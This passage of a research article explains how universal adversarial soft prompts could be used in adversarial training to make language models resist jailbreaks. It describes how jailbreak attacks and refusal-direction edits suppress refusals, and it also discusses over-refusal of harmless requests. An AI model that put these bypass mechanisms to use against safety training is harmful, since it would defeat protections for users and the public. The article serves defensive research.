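# Universal adversarial soft prompts for training language models to resist jailbreaks

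## Soft prompts, jailbreaks and adversarial training

A soft prompt is a short sequence of learned vectors added to a language model's input alongside the vectors for ordinary words. It is universal if the same sequence works for many different requests. Researchers invented soft prompts as an efficient way to adapt a model to a new task, but developers can also use them to train a model to resist misuse. The developer first trains a universal soft prompt that makes harmful instructions resemble harmless ones in the model's internal computations, then trains the model to refuse those instructions even with the soft prompt in place. This may also teach the model to refuse when a user disguises a harmful request in ordinary text. No published study appears to test the whole procedure, so the evidence for it comes from research on its parts and on closely related methods.

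### From an instruction to an answer

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. Tokens are units from a fixed vocabulary, often whole words and sometimes fragments. Software first splits an instruction such as "Name three rivers in France" into tokens. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a vector from a table that has one for every token in the vocabulary. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) reports that each vector has 4,096 entries in Llama 3 8B, a model with about 8 billion adjustable numbers, called weights. If the instruction comes to five tokens, it enters the model as five rows of 4,096 numbers.

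These rows then pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3 8B). In each layer, an attention step updates every row with information from the rows before it, and then a small neural network transforms each row separately. The vector at a token position after a given layer is called a hidden representation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. A program picks a likely token, perhaps the first piece of "Loire", appends it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete.

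Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so anything at the start of the input can influence every later position in every layer. The hidden representations also contain information about the kind of request the model is processing. The refusal direction is the difference between their average over harmful instructions and their average over harmless ones.

### Refusal training and jailbreaks

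A model that has only learned to continue text may answer a question about building a weapon with a list of steps. Developers change this by fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Each example pairs an input x with a desired answer y, and training adjusts the weights θ to raise the probability of that answer, token by token:

$$\log \Pr_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{i} \log \Pr_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

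In refusal training, x is a harmful request and y is a refusal. Developers often add a stage in which the model learns from people's preferences between answers.

Training models to refuse is the most common approach to safety, according to *ALTSTEER* (2026), which also reports the criticism that such training can remain shallow, teaching models to produce refusal phrases without making them dependably safe. OpenAI has partly moved away from this approach. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how the company trained GPT-5 to judge whether its output is safe, instead of simply accepting or refusing each request, so that the model could give partial, non-actionable help in borderline cases. Most jailbreak research still tries to protect refusal behaviour.

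A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The attacker might wrap the request in a role-play or a hypothetical scenario, or attach a string of extra text. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes this as a failure of invariance, in which the model's answer changes with the wording of a request even though the harmful intent stays the same. Training on known jailbreaks gives only limited protection, because a request can be reworded in practically unlimited ways and an attacker can choose one that the developer did not collect.

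### What a soft prompt is

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, introduced prompt tuning, the technique from which the soft prompt in its present form comes. An ordinary prompt consists of tokens, and since nobody can move a small distance from one word to the next, finding the best wording takes trial and error. Lester and colleagues dropped the requirement that a prompt consist of tokens. If an instruction has n tokens and the model's vectors have d entries, the embedded instruction is an n × d matrix X. The soft prompt is a second matrix P of size k × d, and the model receives the two stacked together:

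$$[P; X] \in \mathbb{R}^{(k+n) \times d}$$

The model then runs as usual. During training, a gradient computed from the error in the model's output shows which way to adjust each number to reduce that error. Prompt tuning adjusts only P and leaves the model's weights frozen.

For k = 20 and d = 4,096, the soft prompt has 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 trainable values, about one hundred-thousandth of the number of weights in Llama 3 8B. Prefix tuning, a related technique, inserts trainable vectors at every layer instead of only at the input. With 20 vectors per layer, it would need 32 times as many values in the same model, or about 2.6 million.

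A soft prompt can have a large effect even though it contains few numbers. Lester and colleagues tested prompt tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English-language comprehension tasks, using different sizes of Google's T5 model. In the largest, with 11 billion weights, prompt tuning matched the quality of retraining the entire model, and even a prompt of one vector performed well. Prompts longer than 20 vectors brought only marginal gains at any model size. These results show how much a soft prompt can change a frozen model's behavior, but because the tasks were harmless, they don't show whether a soft prompt can make a model treat a harmful request as harmless.

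The vectors in a soft prompt need not match any words. Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary entries nearest to their trained vectors and found clusters of related words, but the sequences as a whole made little sense. A developer who has trained an attacking soft prompt therefore cannot tell what sort of attack it represents just by reading the nearest words.

A 20-token text prefix must take its rows from the model's embedding table, while a soft prompt of the same length can take any values, including those rows. The best possible soft prompt is therefore at least as strong as the best text in the same position. A soft prompt is also much easier to improve, because training can follow a gradient. A defender might want to use soft prompts for these reasons, even though they only simulate attacks on most deployed systems. Inserting one requires access to the inside of the model,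 and a user typing into a chat window can send only tokens.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training means attacking a model during training and teaching it to behave correctly under the attack. The standard formulation comes from image recognition, where changes too small for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel a picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

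$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here x is an image from the data 𝒟, y is its correct label, δ is a change to the image, 𝒮 is the set of changes the attacker may make, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Training alternates between two steps. The inner step holds the weights θ fixed and searches for the allowed change to each image that most increases the loss. The outer step updates the weights to reduce the loss on the changed images.

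If the value of the whole expression is small, no change in 𝒮 can do much harm. This is a guarantee of sorts, but it covers only changes in 𝒮 and depends on the inner step finding the worst case or something close to it. Mądry and colleagues checked the inner step by restarting their attack from 100,000 random points around individual images, and the attacks ended at very similar losses. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their trained networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits but only 46% on CIFAR10, a harder set of small colour photographs.

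Language models have no obvious counterpart to a barely visible change of pixels, so researchers have to decide what the training adversary (the simulated attacker) may do. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises current practice as simulating failures and then training the model to correct them. They object that existing methods usually steer every simulated attack towards a fixed harmful text, or derive it from a fixed set of harmful and harmless examples, and so produce failures that are too similar. A defence built on a single soft prompt could have the same problem.

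With a universal soft prompt as the training adversary, the problem takes a slightly different form:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{P} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \big[ L(\theta, [P; x], y) \big]$$

Now x is a harmful request and y is a refusal. The maximum is now taken outside the average, because one P has to work for all the requests at once. On average, the best shared prompt can never do more damage than prompts fitted to each request separately. The defender accepts a weaker adversary because it takes less compute to train against, as a single optimisation serves the entire training set.

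The formula is also an idealisation of this method. The inner step moves the hidden representations of harmful requests towards a benign target, the region where harmless instructions lie, rather than directly maximising the loss L that the outer step reduces. If the model can still refuse a request whose representation has reached that region, the attack is poor and the outer step has little to correct. The reasoning of Mądry and colleagues therefore motivates the method, but their guarantee does not apply to it.

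### Protective and adversarial soft prompts

Work on jailbreaks uses soft prompts in two opposite ways, and readers can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other. A protective soft prompt stays in the input after deployment and pushes the model towards safe answers. An adversarial soft prompt pushes the model towards unsafe answers during training, and the developer then discards it and deploys only the changed weights.

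*Soft Begging* (Ostermann, Baum and colleagues, 2024) proposes defending a model by placing a soft prompt at the front of every input. The name refers to adding a line of text that begs the model to ignore malicious instructions, which rarely works. The soft prompt would replace that line. Training uses clean prompts, corrupted versions of them, and the outputs each produces. It adjusts the soft prompt until the corrupted prompt yields the clean output. The model's weights stay frozen, and a developer could train separate soft prompts for different types of attack. Ostermann and colleagues conjecture that learned vectors will always control a model better than text does, but they report no experiments.

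Protective soft prompts have been tested on a related problem. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, used one to stop applications from revealing their hidden instructions. It resisted leaks about as well as the best earlier defences and improved usability by over 33% on average. Yang and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged because one model often serves many products, and retraining it for one of them could damage the others.

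Adversarial use of soft prompts changes the model's weights, which affects every request, including harmless ones, so side effects matter a great deal for this method. However, the deployed model needs no extra vectors in its input, so running it without them does not remove the defence. Some methods use both attacking and protective prompts. Prompt Adversarial Tuning, for example, trains an attacking prompt to build a protective one, so its results belong with those for protective prompts.

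### Measuring success and over-refusal

The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "judge" for whatever marks each answer as a success or failure for the attacker. The judge may be a person, a search for certain phrases or another language model.

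Judges make mistakes, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that the reported rate can therefore differ from the true one. If α is the true rate, the judge reports on average

$$\alpha \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \mathrm{FPR}$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. A model with a true rate of 10% then scores 18%, and a model with a true rate of 2% scores 11.6%. A fivefold difference in safety has shrunk to a factor of about one and a half.

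The way researchers count attempts matters just as much. An attack that works on 5% of independent tries has a 64% chance of working at least once in twenty. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly, and they find that published comparisons often fail to meet these conditions. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) scores refusal and harm separately, because a model that does not refuse may still not have complied, so the absence of a refusal is not enough to count as success.

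A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, especially those that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine programming question that looks harmful because of the word "kill". The paper notes that strengthening a model's safety training can make it refuse such questions more often, along with dangerous ones.

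XSTest, a common test set, contains 250 safe prompts written to resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts. OR-Bench is a larger collection of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses both test sets and counts indirect as well as direct refusals. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) chooses between trained models using the harmonic mean of their safety and helpfulness scores. This mean is zero if either score is zero, so a model that refuses every request scores zero. The same paper cautions that its harmless test prompts are not typical of what users ask. A 20% refusal rate on such a set therefore does not mean that a model refuses a fifth of ordinary requests.

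## Why a harmful request can look harmless inside the model

Training a soft prompt to move harmful requests towards the benign target is a sensible way to simulate attacks if real jailbreaks do much the same thing inside the model. The argument that they do has four steps:

1. Models represent harmful and harmless instructions differently.
2. Whether a model refuses depends on that difference.
3. Successful jailbreaks reduce the difference.
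4. A training adversary that reduces the difference directly therefore simulates many jailbreaks at once.

Researchers need access to the hidden layers to test any of this, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models with at most 13 billion weights.

### The refusal direction

The argument needs a way to measure the difference. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, use a definition from earlier work by Arditi and colleagues (2024). For layer l, the refusal direction is

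$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h^{(l)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h^{(l)}(x)$$

Here H is a set of harmful instructions and B is a set of harmless ones. Yu and colleagues sampled 500 harmful instructions from the AdvBench dataset and 500 ordinary ones from Alpaca. The vector h⁽ˡ⁾(x) is the hidden representation at the last position of the request, where the model is about to begin its answer. Dividing r by its length gives a vector r̂ of length 1, and the dot product r̂·h measures how far a request lies along the refusal direction.

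Suppose hidden representations had only two entries. Two harmful requests are at (4, 6) and (6, 4), with mean (5, 5), and two harmless requests are at (1, 1) and (3, 1), with mean (2, 1). The refusal direction is (5, 5) − (2, 1) = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful requests score 7.2 and 6.8, and the harmless ones score 1.4 and 2.6.

To make a harmful request look harmless along this direction, Yu and colleagues replace its score with c, the average score of the harmless requests:

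$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r + c\,\hat r$$

In the example, c is 2, so the request at (4, 6) moves to (0.88, 1.84). It now scores 2, in the middle of the harmless range, and its component at right angles to the refusal direction is unchanged. Without the last term, it would have moved to (−0.32, 0.24) and scored 0, lower than either harmless request. Yu and colleagues tried this simpler version in small early experiments, and the model's performance dropped significantly, possibly because such representations are unlike any the model normally computes.

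### Harmful and harmless requests occupy different regions

The first step of the argument has good support. In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 turn harmful prompts from AdvBench into similar safe ones, so that "how to steal personal information" became "how to protect personal information". They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish the two kinds using only the model's hidden representations. In Llama 2 7B, all three types of probe reached nearly 99% accuracy from about the tenth layer onwards. The pairing makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of AdvBench with Alpaca, because those collections also differ in subject and phrasing, which affect the difference between their average representations along with harmfulness.

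Jain, Lubana and colleagues had earlier studied how safety training produces the separation in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024). They built an artificial language in which each input combines a task with something to perform it on, and neither part is unsafe alone. In English, "design a bomb" is unsafe, while "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are safe. They trained small models on this language, applied three kinds of safety training, and measured whether each input's hidden activations lay closer to the average safe input or the average unsafe one. Safety training separated the inputs into two clusters, and more effective methods moved the clusters further apart. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B showed a similar pattern on ordinary English instructions.

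Jain and colleagues also found that the change in the weights acted strongly on unsafe inputs and had almost no effect on safe ones. It reshaped the unsafe cluster, so that a single direction accounted for nearly 62% of the variance within it, compared with 12% in the safe cluster. This fits well with the idea that refusal depends in large part on one direction.

### Refusal depends on more than one direction

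A difference between two groups of representations might not affect what the model does, so researchers test it by changing the representation and observing the model's answer. *Minionese* (2026) summarises the original result of Arditi and colleagues, who found that removing the refusal direction suppresses refusals of harmful requests and that adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

The effect varies between models. When Yu and colleagues moved requests to the harmless average along the refusal direction, the share that received harmful answers rose from 10.4% to 53.3% in Llama 3 8B, from 41.1% to 85.6% in Mistral 7B and from 28.7% to 92.8% in Gemma 7B. Refusal clearly depends on the direction in all three, but Llama still gave no harmful answer to nearly half the requests, so something else must also matter there.

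One possibility is that refusal has several directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, questions with missing information and requests for things a model cannot do. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were close to 0. Yet adding any of the directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless.

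Removing directions gave a less uniform result. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals collapsed, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in categories unrelated to safety. This matters little here, because a defender against jailbreaks cares about safety refusals. A more serious problem is that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), as *Minionese* describes their work, found whole families of directions that can each control refusal. An adversary that removes only one could leave the others working, which weakens the second step if "that difference" means a single line. A soft prompt, however, can shift a representation in any direction that the model's layers allow, so it could in principle reduce several components of refusal at once.

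Another objection is that a model can be in a state that resembles refusal and still give a harmful answer. Park and Kim (2026), in *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety*, let three models begin answering harmful requests and then forced a short phrase into the answer, such as the opening of a "detailed guide". Just before each insertion, they measured how closely the model's hidden representation matched the average for refused requests rather than the average for requests the model had complied with. Most matched the refusal average closely, but the insertion usually led to a harmful answer anyway. In Mistral 7B, it did so most often where the match was closest. Inserting the phrase as soon as Llama 3.1 8B entered a refusal-like state raised its rate of harmful answers on AdvBench from 0.19% to 92.12%, according to one of their two judges.

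This also weakens the second step, because a large difference between harmful and harmless representations does not guarantee that a refusal will last. The representations may still matter. Park and Kim found that the inserted phrase moved the hidden state sharply towards the region for compliance, so state and behaviour still changed together. Their experiment differs from the present method because they calculated the direction from representations in the answer instead of the request, and because their attacker needs control over the model's half of the conversation, which some services allow but an ordinary chat window does not.

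### What successful jailbreaks change

The third step is about what jailbreaks do when nobody has edited the hidden layers. Yu and colleagues tested this most directly. They used 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection, to attack Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B in four ways. GCG uses gradients to search for a string of tokens to attach to the request. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly until one version works. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm. The fourth attack uses a fixed set of human-written templates. These attacks produce very different text, so a common effect inside the model would be informative.

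For each attack, Yu and colleagues kept only the prompts that succeeded. They subtracted the average hidden representation of the plain requests from that of the same requests under attack, and compared the resulting shift with the reverse of the refusal direction. As a baseline, they compared the shift with a direction obtained by splitting their instructions into two groups at random. In all three models, and in every layer except the earliest, all four attacks moved requests towards the harmless side significantly more than chance.

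The similarity was only partial. A cosine of 0.5 is around the top of the range that Yu and colleagues plot for Llama and Mistral (Gemma's goes higher), and at that value the refusal direction accounts for only a quarter of the shift's squared length. Some of the movement in other directions must come from the extra text that an attack adds, but the measurement can't show how much of that movement helps the attack.

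Yu and colleagues therefore also reran the successful jailbreaks, resetting each one's score along the refusal direction to the average for the original harmful requests. Success rates fell sharply for all four attacks, with no loss in the quality of the model's answers. This is good evidence that the attacks needed to lower the score to succeed.

Jain and colleagues had found something similar in their artificial language. Against one safety-trained model, their strongest simulated jailbreak succeeded 97.2% of the time and their weakest 31.5%. Among the successful jailbreaks, those from stronger attacks had activations closer to those of safe inputs. The weight changes from safety training strongly affected how the model processed plain unsafe inputs, but barely affected how it processed the jailbreaks. One of the attacks appended learned vectors to the input, much like an adversarial soft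 prompt, and it followed the same trend. But Jain and colleagues trained those vectors to obtain a particular output, so the move towards safe inputs was a by-product, whereas the soft prompt here is trained to produce that move.

Other results fit the third step less well. He and colleagues applied their probes to seven kinds of jailbreak that had succeeded. In Llama 2 7B, jailbreaks that disguise a request as code to complete, a table to fill in or a layered story looked safe to the probes in every layer. Prompts from AutoDAN and PAIR looked safe in the early layers but harmful in the last ones. The early results are weak evidence because the probes became accurate only around the tenth layer, but the late results are harder to dismiss. For one PAIR prompt, He and colleagues converted the hidden representations into their most likely next words and found words of refusal through to the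 final layer, even though the jailbreak succeeded. This need not contradict Yu and colleagues, who measured the direction of an average shift in other models, because a jailbreak can move a request towards the harmless region without getting it there.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) suggests another reason for the mixed results. Chat software wraps each request in a template, so a few marker tokens follow the user's last word. In the model's hidden representations at that last word, requests grouped mainly by whether they were harmful, even when the model went on to make the wrong decision. At the last marker, they grouped mainly by whether the model refused. Removing the markers also reduced Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful AdvBench requests from 96% to 58.9%.

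Zhao and colleagues showed that the directions from the two positions have different effects. They took harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room, and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction from the last word changed the model's answer to "Yes". Adding the refusal direction from the last marker left it at "No", because a refusal might also begin with "No". They also found that some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

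This weakens the strong form of the third step. A jailbreak that lowers the score at the end of the template may have made the model less inclined to refuse without making the request look harmless. The designer of a soft prompt also has to choose where in the input to apply the benign target, since shifting only the last position might suppress refusal and leave the harmfulness signal intact. The choice of layer could matter too. *HARC* (2026) finds that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B diverge most in the late layers, and hypothesises that some jailbreaks exploit the gap between them.

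Jailbreak prompts also have distinctive hidden representations. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) examined eight models layer by layer. Three were base models without instruction training, three were instruction-tuned, one had been stripped of its safety behaviour, and one used an alternative to the usual attention layers. For each layer, they compressed each prompt's hidden representations into 20 numbers and trained a small classifier to separate jailbreak prompts from benign ones. The classifiers were reliable in all eight models, often from an early layer. The base models had no refusal training, so their classifiers must have relied on something other than a learned tendency to refuse.

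Kadali and Papalexakis also used these classifiers to decide which layers to skip in the stripped Llama 3.1 8B. Skipping them stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and preserved normal answers to 94 of 100 benign prompts. But they counted broken or incoherent output as a successful defence, so the model may not have recognised all 78 requests as harmful.

These findings are compatible with the third step, because a prompt can lie close to harmless requests along the refusal direction and still be easy to distinguish from them along other directions. Kadali and Papalexakis mostly used role-play prompts and attempts to override the model's instructions, and a classifier may detect that style without detecting harmful intent. They did not test GCG or PAIR, and they do not claim that the layers where prompts separate best are the ones that make a jailbreak work.

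### From real jailbreaks to a simulated one

Even if jailbreaks do reduce the difference, it doesn't follow that reducing it artificially is a good substitute for them. Yu and colleagues offer some support for this. For each HarmBench request that a model refused, they compared a shift based on the refusal direction with 99 random shifts of the same size, and ranked all 100 by how much they favoured compliance over refusal. Shifts based on directions from the last few layers ranked close to the most damaging. They conclude that the refusal direction approximates the worst possible shift, but the comparison is lenient. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random shift is very unlikely to help an attacker, and an optimiser might find one much more damaging than the best of the 99. Stronger evidence is that training models with the direction removed also made them more resistant to ordinary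 jailbreaks.

The simulation does not include every attack, so the fourth step can cover only jailbreaks that act on the request. The insertions that Park and Kim studied take effect after the answer has begun and do not change the representation of the request. A model could learn to refuse every request that a soft prompt disguises and still have no practice at returning to a refusal partway through an answer.

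Its coverage also depends on the examples that define "harmless". Yu and colleagues noticed that many of the GCG attacks that still worked after their training pushed the model into Italian or very colloquial English, far from the Alpaca instructions used to compute their refusal direction. They recommend using more varied instructions. A benign target built from polite English questions would presumably have the same gap.

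A more basic problem is that a representation may look benign because it no longer encodes the original request. A real jailbreak has to preserve the request's meaning to be useful to the attacker, but a soft prompt trained only to reach the benign target does not. In the data of He and colleagues, the harmless partner of "how to steal personal information" is "how to protect personal information". A soft prompt that moved the first request exactly onto the second would score perfectly, but it would have replaced the question instead of disguising it. The model would then answer about protecting data, leaving nothing harmful to train against. Worse, if the outer step still required a refusal, it would teach the model to refuse what it had processed as a harmless question.

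This objection does not apply to the first three steps, since the jailbreaks in those experiments did produce harmful answers. It applies to the fourth, and it applies more to a soft prompt than to the formula of Yu and colleagues, which changes one component at each layer and keeps the rest. It also suggests that a soft prompt should not erase every sign of harm, because the model would then have nothing to learn from. Real jailbreaks often leave such signs elsewhere in the representation, and a model that learns to use them becomes harder to jailbreak. Before the outer step begins, a developer can check for the problem by reading the answers that the model gives with the soft prompt in place. If they are specific and harmful, the model is still responding to the harmful request.

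## Training one soft prompt to shift many requests

The inner step trains the soft prompt while the model's weights stay fixed. The developer collects a set H of harmful instructions, chooses a set Λ of layers, and searches for the soft prompt P that brings those instructions closest, on average, to a benign target. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(P) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H}\;\sum_{l \in \Lambda}\big\lVert h^{(l)}([P;x]) - t^{(l)}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

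The vector h⁽ˡ⁾([P; x]) is the hidden representation of request x at layer l when the soft prompt P precedes it, and t⁽ˡ⁾(x) is the benign target for that request. The double bars with the exponent mean squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors' entries.

This kind of loss has worked in a related defence. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) sums squared distances between hidden representations over every layer of a model. It trains the model's weights instead of a soft prompt, and it moves the representations of a jailbreak towards those of the same harmful request in plain form. This makes the disguised request look as harmful as the plain one. The inner step has the opposite aim of making a plain harmful request look harmless.

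### Choosing the benign target

The simplest target is the average hidden representation of a set B of harmless instructions:

$$t^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} h^{(l)}(b)$$

Yu and colleagues moved requests to this average along the refusal direction only. The loss above measures distance in every direction, which has a side effect. Write m for the target at one layer, hᵢ for the representation of request i with the soft prompt in place, and h̄ for the average of those representations. Then

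$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert h_i - m\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar h - m\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert h_i - \bar h\rVert^2$$

The first term on the right falls when the requests as a group move towards the target. The second falls when the requests become more alike, so the soft prompt can reduce the loss by making a question about burglary and a question about forged passports look the same.

Ordinary harmless requests don't lie exactly at their average either. In the earlier two-dimensional example of the refusal direction, the harmless requests at (1, 1) and (3, 1) are each at a squared distance of 1 from their average at (2, 1). A developer can therefore treat the target as a region and count only the distance beyond what is typical for harmless requests.

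A paired target gives each harmful request x its own harmless partner b(x), such as the safe versions that He and colleagues had GPT-4 write. The target is then h⁽ˡ⁾(b(x)). Each partner shares its request's subject, so the requests can stay distinct from one another. A request and its partner usually differ in length, so it isn't obvious which positions to compare. Shah and colleagues solve this by working backwards from the end of both inputs until the tokens differ, which typically leaves about six tokens that close the user's turn and open the model's. Soft prompt training could use those positions too, but Zhao and colleagues found the clearest sign of harmfulness at the user's last word, so it would be safer to include that position as well.

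Some requests have no natural partner. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, replaced pairs with a harmfulness classifier in one version of their defence, which trains the model's own layers. The same idea gives a third target for a soft prompt. Let c(h) be the probability, according to the classifier, that a representation belongs to a harmful request. The loss becomes

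$$\mathcal{L}_c(P) = -\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H}\log\big(1 - c(h([P;x]))\big)$$

A request that the classifier scores at 0.9 for harmfulness contributes 2.30 to the sum, and one that it scores at 0.1 contributes only 0.11. Once a request is clearly on the harmless side, moving it further barely reduces the sum, so the soft prompt can leave the representation of the request's subject and wording unchanged. However, a classifier is reliable only for representations like those in its training data. Gradient training can find a representation that the classifier scores as harmless but that is unlike that of any harmless request, and the model may still refuse.

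The mean target is a reasonable first experiment because it needs only two lists of instructions. Pairs take more work to prepare but make the soft prompt less likely to merge unrelated requests. With a classifier, it makes sense to also measure how far the result is from real harmless requests, since the classifier's score does not measure that.

### Training on the answer instead

The usual alternative is to train the adversary on what the model writes. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the formula for targeted latent adversarial training, in which the adversary is a small change to the hidden layers, fitted to each request. Every request x comes with a harmless answer y and a harmful answer ỹ. Applied to a shared soft prompt, the objective would be

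$$\max_P \; \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H}\big[\log \Pr(\tilde y \mid [P;x]) - \log \Pr(y \mid [P;x])\big]$$

This objective measures the defender's concern much more directly. If the soft prompt makes the harmful answer likely, it has defeated the model's refusal training, wherever the hidden representations end up. The objective also penalises a soft prompt that erases the request, because without the request the model is unlikely to produce an answer specific to it.

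On the other hand, the developer needs a harmful answer for every training request, and the soft prompt learns to produce that particular answer. Chen and colleagues object to fixed answers for this reason. A distance loss requires no harmful answers and does not fix the wording of the output. It also takes slightly less compute, since it can stop at the last layer in Λ. But a small distance does not guarantee a harmful answer.

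Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that a loss on hidden layers can still be enough. Their adversary adds vectors to an early layer that are chosen to cause large, consistent changes in a later one, without using a target answer or a benign target. In one run with 64 such vectors, the share of outputs that their judge scored as harmful rose from 17% before training to 67% after nine updates. However, these vectors act directly on a hidden layer, while a soft prompt can only act through the input.

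### One prompt for many requests

The earlier point that a shared soft prompt can never beat prompts fitted to each request holds for every loss described above. Write Lᵢ(P) for the loss on request i. For any shared P, this is at least as large as the smallest loss that some prompt could achieve on that request alone. Averaging over n requests gives

$$\min_P \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(P) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{P_i} L_i(P_i)$$

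The two sides are equal only if a single prompt is the best possible for every request.

The gap arises because a shared shift can remove only what the requests have in common. Suppose two harmful requests are at (4, 1) and (4, −1), the benign target is (0, 0), and the adversary can only move a request by adding a vector. If it must add the same vector to both, the best choice is (−4, 0), which moves them to (0, 1) and (0, −1) and leaves each at a squared distance of 1 from the target. If it can choose a separate vector for each request, (−4, −1) and (−4, 1) move both exactly onto the target.

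In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) proved the same inequality for changes to images and also considered the cases in between. They split each training batch into groups and computed one change per group. Whenever they doubled the group size, the adversary's strongest possible attack stayed equally strong or became weaker. A developer could similarly train several soft prompts, each for a different group of harmful requests. This would produce a stronger adversary than a single prompt and take less compute than training one prompt per request.

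Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that adversarial vectors for language models can become weaker when they are shared across too many requests. They varied the number of harmful requests used to train each set of shared vectors in Qwen2.5 7B. As the number rose from 2 to 8, the vectors produced harmful answers more often, presumably because they relied less on the details of particular requests. Beyond 8, they did so less often. Models trained against these vectors were also most robust when the number was about 8. The best number may be higher for a soft prompt of 20 vectors, which has more capacity than one vector added to a layer.

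The shift with the lowest average loss can also bring fewer requests to the target than another shift would. Suppose three requests lie on a line at positions 2, 2 and 14, with the target at 0. The shared shift that minimises the average squared distance is −6, which moves them to −4, −4 and 8, so none of them reaches the target. A shift of −2 has a higher average loss, 48 instead of 32, but puts two of the three exactly on the target. One way to favour the second result is to cap the loss that any one request can contribute, which limits the effect of a distant request on the average.

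Mummadi and colleagues used a cap for a related reason. Their adversary maximised the image classifier's average error. Because the error on each image has no upper limit, the adversary could raise the average by causing extremely confident mistakes on a few images while leaving others correctly classified. A soft prompt trained on answers would have the same problem, because it can keep making a refusal less likely without limit.

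A weaker adversary is not necessarily a worse one to train against. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, trained image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 collection and attacked them with changes shared across all images:

| Training | Accuracy under shared attack | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 9.2% | 95.2% |
| A separate change for each image | 86.1% | 87.25% |
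| One shared change | 91.8% | 93.5% |

Training against the shared change gave better protection and reduced accuracy on clean images less. It took only about twice as much computation as ordinary training, because Shafahi and colleagues kept one change throughout and improved it a little at each step. However, the table covers only resistance to shared attacks. A jailbreak template that works on many requests resembles a shared attack, but methods such as GCG and PAIR can fit an attack to a single request, and training with the shared prompt doesn't directly expose the model to those.

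The shared prompt must at least work on requests outside its training set, or the model could learn to resist it only on the requests in that set. Schwinn and colleagues (2024) found in *Soft Prompt Threats* that universal soft prompts can generalise in this way. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) trained soft prompts to make reasoning models give wrong answers in arithmetic, and with enough vectors the prompts remained quite effective on problems held out from training.

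### How a soft prompt moves a representation

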